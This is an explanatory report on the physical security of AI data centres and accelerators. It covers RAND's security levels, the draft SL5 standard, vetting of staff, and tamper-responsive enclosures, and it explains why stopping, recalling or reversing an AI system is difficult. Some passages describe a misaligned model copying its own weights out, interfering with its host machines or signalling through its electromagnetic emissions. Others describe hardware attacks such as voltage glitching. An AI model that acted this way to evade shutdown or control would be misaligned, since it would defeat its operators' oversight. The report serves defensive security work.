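# Physical security of AI hardware and the difficulty of switching AI systems off

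## Stopping, recalling and reversing an AI system

Physical security of AI hardware means protecting the chips, buildings, cables and power supplies behind AI systems from theft, tampering and sabotage. It also affects how people could switch an AI system off. An AI model is a file of numbers that can run wherever somebody has the file and suitable machines, so who can start or stop it depends on who controls the file and the machines.

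### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A developer finds them by training, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and using them to produce an answer is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, so developers run them on accelerators, which are chips designed for that arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also make their own. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains and runs its models on chips from all three, according to the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The accelerators are in data centres, and much of the architecture of these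 data centres comes from supercomputing, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

Training a model is a far bigger single job than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years, and cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers spread the work over many chips, so a job of 5,000 GPU-years, for example, takes 20,000 chips three months. That many chips in constant communication need a large site with its own heavy electricity supply and cooling plant, and such a site is hard to hide.

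Running a finished model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so they are unsuitable for pricing a model today, but the gap between the two costs matters more here than the exact amounts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, which consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, likewise describes weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and that a thief can easily use.

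A single running copy of a model needs enough accelerators to hold the weights in memory. If the weights take up a few terabytes, that means several servers, perhaps a rack or two. A service with millions of users needs far more machines, but most of them hold additional copies of the same weights and can be in different buildings or countries. A government that wants to end inference therefore has to find every place that holds a copy of the weights, whereas to prevent a training run it has to watch only a small number of large sites.

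### Three things that "switching off" can mean

Stopping an AI system means halting it while it is running. Recalling it means removing every copy from use, so that nobody can start it again. Reversing it means undoing its effects, including people's dependence on it. People use "switching it off" for all three, but stopping a running AI model does not recall or reverse it, because other copies may still be available to run and what the model produced remains after it stops.

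Suppose a company trains a model and deploys it in two ways. It serves the model to the public from its own data centre through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and receive text back without access to the weights. It also licenses the weights to a bank, which runs them on machines in its own building. RAND calls these "public API deployment" and "on-premises deployment". After discovering that the model writes subtly faulty software, the company wants to withdraw it.

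The company can easily stop the copy in its own data centre by refusing incoming requests, ending the processes on its servers or, at worst, cutting the power. Recall is harder because the company has to find and delete every copy of the weights it holds, including those on serving machines, in backups and in research clusters. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, remarked that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink. Deleting the weights does not reverse the system's effects. The faulty code is still in customers' products, where somebody has to find and repair it piece by piece, and firms that reorganised their work around the service have to reorganise it again.

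Unless the hardware has some built-in remote control, only the bank can stop its copy of the model. A licence may require the bank to delete the file, but the company cannot see from outside whether a backup survives. Reversing the model's actions at the bank is harder still, since the company may have no record of them.

| | Copy in the company's data centre | Copy on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|
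| Stop | Yes, at once | Only with the bank's help, or through controls in the hardware |
| Recall | Yes, if the company has kept track of every file | The company can demand deletion but cannot confirm it |
| Reverse | Only by repairing the effects one at a time | The same, perhaps without logs to work from |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The company can carry out such an order because it owns or rents the machines the service depends on. But the weights can stay on disk throughout a suspension, ready to run again when it ends.

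Stopping an AI system may not stop the model behind it. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, distinguishes a model from the systems that people build on it, each with its own interface, data and filters. Many systems can use the same model, so withdrawing a chat product leaves the same weights at work in every other product that uses them. Once the weights are public, they cannot be recalled. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

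### What physical security has to keep out

Most accounts put theft first, in large part because stolen weights are hard to recall. A thief who has the weights needs only accelerators to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks he might infer from the weights. He can also strip out the developer's safety training, as Thiergart points out, and no one monitors what he asks the model. The defender's one advantage is that nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation. The file has to leave through a cable or on a physical device, which is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". RAND's list of routes to physical access runs from planted devices to armed break-in and military takeover. At the cheap end, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

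An attacker can sabotage an AI system without copying it, by corrupting the training data, tampering with the model or damaging the site. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on defence against state attackers, argues that this threat grows as rivals catch up, since a country that has drawn level gains little from theft but a good deal from slowing the other side down. She expects the incentive to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, when a sabotaged developer might never catch up. Even covert sabotage, whose effects may at first be gradual, could set it back substantially. This is speculative, and the race may not take the form she expects, but sabotage would still remain attractive after theft had lost its value.

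Insiders can do either, because they already have badges and passwords and know what is worth taking. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many attack routes but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

The last threat is the model itself. A system that writes and runs code inside a data centre has access that few outsiders get, and if its goals diverge from its operators' it might copy its weights elsewhere or interfere with the machines that host it. Thiergart would treat such systems as a new type of insider. She doubts that any containment would hold a far more capable system indefinitely, but defends it as a way to gain time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from outside her group. In its ranking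 exercise, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society placed the study of attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that hosts them fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest, which they disclose, because they work for firms that sell security testing or tools for monitoring AI agents.

A fast, reliable way to halt a data centre lets an operator stop a misbehaving model, but a saboteur could also use it to shut the machines down. Its designers therefore have to decide how difficult it should be to use.

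### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its scale from the attacker's side. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, drew up a list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimated with the experts' help how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. A security level is then the set of measures that ought to defeat one class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, keep the same classes for a different asset, the know-how behind AI models, and reprint the definitions:

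| Level | Attacker it should defeat | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
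| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and requires them to use narrow software interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. From SL4 on, RAND considers software alone insufficient at the critical points and calls for hardware limits on how much data can leave. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security.

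RAND worded its claim for the highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than those for the lower levels. It said that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of them, and it added that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts also disagreed more as the levels rose, so the lower levels reflect something close to professional consensus, while the upper ones are a compromise between people who disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

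RAND confined its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and set aside the integrity and availability of models. A high level on its scale means that the weights are hard to steal, but the scale does not measure whether the operator could halt the system quickly.

No company publishes its security level, so outsiders depend on estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. This was her personal judgement and is more than a year old, and her task force exists to promote SL5, so she has some reason to stress how far developers are from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that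 current best practice falls short of SL5, and expects that on the present path SL5 will arrive only after AI systems have automated much of AI research. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has a target date of 2028 or 2029.

That leaves a wide gap between the security companies probably have and what a determined state could do, and some people want rules to close it. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a security standard that would cover models used only inside a company, with minimum requirements strict enough to defeat at least RAND's fourth class of attacker. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could build strongly protected inference sites now, with proven technology. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it recommends them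 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

### Locks that work in both directions

The measures that protect a data center also hinder the people who have to stop an AI system running there. A locked and guarded hall delays an engineer who needs to reach a machine, isolation from outside networks blocks a stop command sent from elsewhere, and on-site generators keep the accelerators running after someone cuts the grid supply. Operators of a better-protected site therefore depend more on having arranged their own access in advance.

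RAND's SL5 measures show that dependence. They rule out any alternative way to retrieve a lost key, and they forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in production. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same principle at their own top level, where the strict constraints allow no exceptions "even if systems are down".

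## Guarded buildings, vetted staff and trusted components

To reach an accelerator at a site built for SL5, an engineer would pass a fence, a guarded building door, a controlled corridor and a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Beyond the chamber, a second authorised person would have to accompany her. Thiergart and colleagues describe most of this route in their draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026).

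### The draft standard and its assumed attacker

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. Thiergart counted about 40 members that May. A year later, its technical track alone had about 100 members from AI developers, government security and companies that rent out data-centre space. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

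Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's top class, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, plus access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. By then, they argue, a model is more valuable to its owner as a researcher than as a product for sale. They therefore want to protect the developer's research and software as well as the weights. They also want to protect the input data, which an attacker could poison, and the outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

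The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 today. The draft therefore covers only measures that have to begin years in advance.

It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls that NIST publishes for US government systems. Many entries in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay specifies them. For example, the catalogue lets an organisation choose where to use entrance vestibules, while the overlay requires them at every entry and exit point of the protected rooms. A company that already follows the catalogue can easily see what SL5 would change. The overlay covers only some of the controls a site would need. Most of the others are to come from existing high-security rules, mainly those the US Defense Department applies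 to cloud systems that hold secret information.

### A person's way in

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adapt it by replacing classified information with model weights and related secrets, and government clearances with a company's own sensitivity levels. In their version, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms.

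Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a protected room called a Red Zone. A researcher who works on the protected network from a San Francisco office therefore needs the same kind of room as the accelerators. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that muffles sound, and windows are forbidden unless required by a safety code. Pipes and ducts must not leave a gap that an intruder could use. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or fifteen if it is in approved containers.

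At the entrance chamber, or mantrap, the engineer proves her identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind her. Phones and cameras stay outside. She may move around inside without an escort only if she holds SenL-5, the highest of the company's five sensitivity levels, and even then two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level down and technicians from the chip supplier, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them throughout, and what they do is logged.

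The company assigns staff to levels according to their access. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources a private employer may lawfully use. Staff at the third level and above report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth level and above also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their referees. SenL-5 staff, who include the custodians of the model weights, also accept restrictions that last after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

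The two-person rule also applies to commands. Operations on the weights require approval from two people, one of them a SenL-5 custodian, and the system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. An attacker who has bribed or blackmailed one employee then still needs another. But in its catalogue, NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of such a rule where public safety needs an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues let each operator decide which commands need two people, and they set no exception for an emergency stop. Requiring two people for the stop command gives an operator more protection against a lone saboteur, but it delays the stop when only one custodian can be reached.

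Frequent repairs make these rules harder to follow. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to NIST. If outside technicians make the repairs, each technician needs an escort, so the site needs many SenL-5 staff on every shift. This enlarges the group of people who could do the most damage.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, prefer to keep most people out of the site. They started from the losses they wanted to avoid, cut every process step they could, and arrived at a special-purpose site with few people, fixed software, no networking and tight limits on what anyone may carry in. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is roughly the SL5 draft's approach. Their slides present design choices but no test of a working site.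 Fixed software would also suit a model in service much better than a research group that changes its code every day, and the SL5 draft mainly addresses such groups.

### A component's way in

The buyer of a chip has to agree on its security functions with the designer before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, because nobody can add a circuit afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that the buyer keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and continuously check them against a single baseline. Under their proposal, contracts extend the security terms to subcontractors, the buyer looks into suppliers four and five steps removed, and outside developers with access to critical parts get their own sensitivity levels.

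When the hardware arrives, inspectors check it for counterfeits and implants. A counterfeit is a part that is not what its label claims, such as a used chip sold as new. An implant is something an attacker has added to a genuine part, such as an extra circuit or altered firmware (the built-in software that starts a device and controls it). Buying only from a list of qualified manufacturers keeps out most counterfeits but does little about implants added in transit. The draft therefore also calls for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. For accelerators, it adds a functional test on a sample, for instance to confirm that the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature.

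Testing a sample of devices can reveal a fault that runs through a whole batch, but it is unlikely to find a single doctored device. If one accelerator out of 20,000 carries an implant and inspectors test 200 at random, they have a one per cent chance of picking it. An attacker inside the factory could alter the whole batch, but could also design the alteration to stay idle until it receives a trigger, so that ordinary tests would miss it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other mechanism. Manufacturers' tests miss even faults that nobody is trying to hide. According to NIST, many defective chips pass these tests and go on to produce wrong arithmetic without any warning.

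The draft recommends spreading orders over several suppliers "where feasible", which would limit the damage from one bad source, but this is often not feasible for accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says that buyers have little leverage because there are few vendors, and NIST describes the supply chain as concentrated, rushed by demand and poorly secured. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only as government contractors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the Commerce Department map the whole chain, including shipping routes and handling, to find where somebody could tamper with a part.

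For most of these steps, Thiergart and colleagues refer readers to NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk, SP 800-161. Their rules for rooms and people are much more specific to AI than their rules for parts.

Firmware deserves particular suspicion because an attacker's changes to it survive most attempts to clean a machine. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor the machine, change its settings and turn it on or off remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove an attacker who has taken over the controller. Such an attacker could shut the machine down, or perhaps prevent the operator from using the controller to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the networks that connect these controllers, vetting firmware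 suppliers and giving the whole management system the strictest class of protection.

### Electromagnetic leakage

A circuit gives off weak radio waves and leaves small ripples on its power line whenever its current changes. Both depend partly on the data the circuit is processing, so an attacker with a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes reconstruct some of that data without touching the machine. This method is far too slow for stealing most weights. At an illustrative rate of a thousand bytes a second, a terabyte would take more than 30 years, but a 32-byte cryptographic key would take a fraction of a second. The attacker could then use the key to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

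The US government uses the name TEMPEST for both the leakage of information through equipment's stray signals and the countermeasures against it. Under the SL5 draft, radio shielding encloses each Red Zone, and dedicated equipment smooths the power supply so that nobody can learn anything from the power line outside. A second layer of shielding surrounds the racks that process protected models, which are in an inner area called a weight enclave. This layer has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

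The second layer guards against a receiver that somebody has already brought into the room. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary its own emissions to send messages out, though they cite no demonstration. They have not settled whether the racks need the full specification, which would affect the cost because every cable and cooling pipe has to enter the metal enclosure without letting radio waves out. Shielding also blocks radio signals from outside, so anyone who wanted to stop the machines would have to send the command by cable or go inside.

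### Why nobody can add these measures in an emergency

A continuous shell under the floor and above the ceiling is straightforward to install in an empty building, but installing one in a hall full of running accelerators means moving the machines out first. Chips take even longer, since security functions need years of development and a buyer who missed the design phase has to wait for a later generation. Vetting staff is also hard to speed up, because the company needs investigators, a way to vet people that employment law allows, and enough people who have already passed. The six months in the task force's plan therefore cover only the last step, after the rooms, chips and staff are ready.

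None of this was ready when Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, called for a national programme. Nevo writes that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against a top-priority state operation, and that one would still be years away even if national security suddenly depended on it. Nevo estimates, without giving a breakdown, that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies are unlikely to pay that on their own, because a theft also harms many people outside the company and because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

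Nevo's cheaper first step is to build small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. Staff could learn the work there, and engineers could find flaws in the design. The sites could also take in a model whose dangers became clear only after training. Some of this work has started. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers, according to her profile at the training programme MATS. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave White House officials 90 days to draw up a computing plan that includes commissioning high-security AI facilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

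### What existing standards leave out

A company that wanted to protect a training site without waiting for SL5 would probably turn to the standards that ordinary data centres use. The Foundation for American Innovation examined where the assumptions behind the most common standards, including NIST's catalogue and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, fail at a site that one company owns and uses to train advanced models. It found the standards sound for their intended purposes, which do not include protecting such a site.

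Ordinary data-centre security monitors the traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators and may be too heavy for inspection equipment to follow. Long training runs also save checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model that existing standards do not sufficiently protect. Outside classified settings, those standards also rarely require adequate shielding against electromagnetic leakage. The foundation proposed an overlay on NIST's catalogue as a remedy, and the SL5 Task Force adopted the same approach a month later, possibly independently.

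NIST agrees that AI data centres lack established standards. Its draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, is a first step towards them, but it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley expects it to matter anyway, and notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts.

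### Whether companies can vet and certify themselves

An attacker with a billion dollars and several years can afford to place a candidate with a clean record. Any evidence against such a person is likely to be in intelligence files that a private employer cannot open. Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting is limited, and they list as an open question whether it is sufficient.

The law further limits vetting. Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer who commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence altogether, because a company cannot sensibly give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Excluding foreigners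 would be a crude solution and would deprive developers of many leading researchers. A 2023 estimate quoted in the article found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The article recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights.

Government help would solve part of this problem, since officials could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. NSPM-11 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to arrange partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, in which they may offer personnel vetting. Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for special screening rules. Government vetting is no guarantee, but it can draw on records that a company will never see, and private checks alone seem unlikely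 to be enough against this attacker.

Self-certification looks weaker still. A chief security officer who refuses approval holds up a site that has cost billions, and answers to the executives who want it open, while a government accreditor loses nothing by refusing to approve a room. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. Customers and officials would learn more from an outside test than from the company's signature. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA try to break in, using physical intrusion and insiders' credentials as well as software.

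### Sabotage as well as theft

Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the SL5 draft includes the integrity and availability of models among its aims. Vetting, escorts and inspection of parts serve those aims reasonably well, because they keep hostile people away from the machines whether they intend theft or sabotage. It is less certain that the building rules do, because ICD 705 exists to keep secrets in. Thiergart and colleagues leave open which parts of it a site should adopt. The choice depends on whether the operator worries mainly about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and the model's own behaviour, so two companies could both follow the draft and build rather different rooms.

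A saboteur may be able to force accelerators to shut down without entering the room, by disabling the cooling plant, which can be outside the Red Zone. The draft also leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Poisoned training data can come in through the approved channel. The draft holds all outside data in a separate staging area until it has passed automated screening, and people review what the software flags, but the draft concedes that the best screening available cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. This version also includes no measures specific to a misaligned model.

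Sabotage by someone with a legitimate reason to be in the building may be the hardest to catch. NIST notes that one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, and machines fail often. A technician who wanted to slow the work could cause a fault that looks like any other, even with an escort standing next to him.

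## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

Guards and escorts protect an accelerator only in the rooms they guard. Someone could still open it in a warehouse or a lorry, and a company that wants to evade a rule can open its own machines at any time. An enclosure puts the protection on the device itself. A tamper-evident enclosure preserves signs of opening for an inspector to find, while a tamper-responsive one detects the opening and immediately erases keys or disables the device.

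Whether a site needs an enclosure that reveals tampering or one that responds to it depends on whether the intruder minds being found out. In *Part II* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small processor that monitors an accelerator's work, with an enclosure to protect both from their owner. They distinguish covert adversaries, who tamper only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who no longer care. The risk of leaving a broken seal deters a company that fears a fine, but not a government that has decided to leave a treaty and wants its accelerators free of restrictions. Against such a government, the device itself has to respond to tampering.

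### Seals, meshes and sensors

The simplest protection is a seal that nobody can remove and replace without visible damage. Inspectors of nuclear material rely on seals together with continuously running cameras, and most data centres already have such cameras. Seals do fail, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War designs could be defeated. They argue, reasonably, that defeating thousands of seals unnoticed in a working data centre is much harder than defeating one.

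Someone has to inspect a seal to discover tampering, but a device enclosed in a conductive mesh can detect an intrusion itself. The enclosure wall contains a fine conductor, folded back and forth to cover the surface, and a circuit inside continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading. Another method uses radio waves. A transmitter inside the box sends them out, a receiver records how they reflect off the contents, and a probe pushed through the wall changes the pattern. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes, so it might miss probes made of other materials.

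Some attacks leave the enclosure intact. For example, a brief change in the supply voltage, timed to when a chip checks a signature, can make the chip accept firmware it should reject. Enclosures therefore also need sensors for voltage, lasers, radiation, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Petrie and Aarne would let each sensor trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker could not defeat the whole system by disabling one part, but a fault in any sensor could then cause a false alarm.

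### Keys that depend on the enclosure

A mesh stops sensing when its power runs out. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this weakness by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce on purpose. Many chips already derive a key this way from their memory cells, but that key only helps identify the chip and does not protect the enclosure around it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses the enclosure instead. When the device starts, it measures the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, computes a key from them and uses the key to decrypt the data it needs. If somebody drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements differ, so the device computes the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data. Once the device is running, the same circuit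 monitors for intrusion and deletes the key if it detects any. Immler, a co-author, described a battery-free envelope of this kind in 2018.

The device has to switch to active monitoring because deriving the key might take seconds, while an attack on a running device may require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne also point out that losing the key disables an accelerator only if it cannot work without the encrypted data. If those data are firmware shared by every accelerator of the same type, one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak a copy that unlocks them all. The key also has to pass through wires and registers inside the chip, where an attacker with fine probes or a laser might read it. They suggest laying out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the mesh.

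### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing a key is quick and needs little energy. If the weights on a server are readable only with a 32-byte key, overwriting those 32 bytes makes terabytes of weights useless to a thief. Petrie and Aarne add that the device must also report the intrusion, since the operator might otherwise load new keys into hardware that an attacker has altered. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate any accelerator that misses one.

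Somebody who wants the accelerator itself, rather than its data, can load other software after the erasure, so the response then has to destroy the hardware's ability to compute. O'Gara and colleagues consider this harder than deleting information. Petrie and Aarne give three ways to do it:

- Capacitors store enough charge to send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs only fairly simple added circuits, so it suits existing designs.
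- Antifuses are tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer can spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern, but has to do so before manufacture.
- Nanothermite, a reactive layer on the chip's surface, burns through critical parts when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental.

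O'Gara and colleagues also suggest putting an essential function into reconfigurable circuits and deleting their configuration. This is less drastic than burning the chip, which is irreversible, because an authorised engineer could presumably restore the configuration later.

Each of these responses stops only one device or one box of devices, and the operator can halt an accelerator without them by cutting the power outside the enclosure.

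### The coprocessors that banks use

Banks have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, in cryptographic coprocessors that hold the keys for tasks such as checking customers' PINs. The coprocessor does its calculations inside the enclosure and returns only the result, so the key never has to appear outside in readable form. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys. A bank with a protected backup can load the keys into a replacement, so a false alarm does little harm.

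The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades these devices on four levels, which have no connection with RAND's five. Summaries by the testing company atsec (2019) and in AMD's *Physical Security* give the physical requirements:

| FIPS 140-3 level | What the device needs physically |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing, and immediate erasure of unprotected keys when somebody opens a cover or door; individually identifiable seals; either protection against abnormal operating conditions or tests showing that they do not compromise security |
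| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions; protection against deliberately induced faults |

At Level 3, an attacker who cuts through a side wall might avoid the switches on the lid, so Level 4 extends detection to every side. Utimaco's vendor page *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes a foil that detects both mechanical and chemical attacks. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated Level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor.

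That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the makers publish little about their defences and a state that had found a way in would probably keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can likely defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. The Level 4 rating also concerns the secrecy of keys. A device can meet it and still be easy to disable, because an intruder only has to trigger the tamper response.

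### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

The draft SL5 standard would require tamper protection for every accelerator in a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues extend this requirement to the computing cores and memory, because both hold unencrypted data while the model runs. The protection would then cover the hottest and busiest parts of the machine, whereas a bank's coprocessor has to protect only a small processor and a few keys.

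A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the accelerators in a rack of 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts of heat, all of which has to cross the protected boundary. If the boundary runs between the chip and its cooler, the mesh must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the boundary surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to get in and out without leaving a path for a tool. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that blocks any straight line into the box, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

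The enclosure also needs openings for cables. An Nvidia H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators, and anyone who taps a cable outside the enclosure can read any unencrypted data it carries. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all that traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and purpose-built encryption circuits might reduce the load.

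Repairs may be the most awkward problem. Petrie and Aarne would prefer, for security, never to reopen a sealed enclosure, but AI hardware fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. A sealed unit would therefore need spare accelerators inside to take over from failed ones. Switching to a spare is easier where every accelerator connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, than in the grid that Google uses for its own chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

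Active sensors also need power while an accelerator is in a crate or on a shelf. O'Gara and colleagues propose a large battery outside the protected boundary and a small one inside. Removing the large battery would start a delay long enough for maintenance, after which the small one would trigger the response. Capacitors could trigger it if the batteries ran down faster than expected. A flat battery would then set off the same response as an attack, so an accelerator forgotten in a warehouse could destroy itself.

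### A boundary around a chip, a board, a rack or a room

A larger boundary is easier to build and leaves more inside it for an attacker to reach. The comparison below draws mainly on Petrie and Aarne:

| Boundary | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The maker can add it early in the supply chain; altering the chip's logic probably takes a tool such as a focused ion beam | The designer has to build it in, and data need encryption as soon as they leave the chip |
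| Board | Covers the connections between an accelerator and the parts beside it; engineers may be able to add it to existing products | It has to fit each board's layout, cooling and connectors |
| Rack | Keeps the fastest links between accelerators inside; can follow a standard size | Something inside fails often, and one breach exposes every accelerator |
| Room | Needs little change to the machines, and repairs can continue | Everybody with permission to enter is already inside it |

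A company can also set up larger boundaries much sooner, for instance by putting seals and cameras in an existing hall. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the start of design to displace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI work. A company can also combine sizes, such as a protected chip inside a sealed rack, so that an attacker has to get bulky laboratory tools through the outer enclosure before starting on the inner one.

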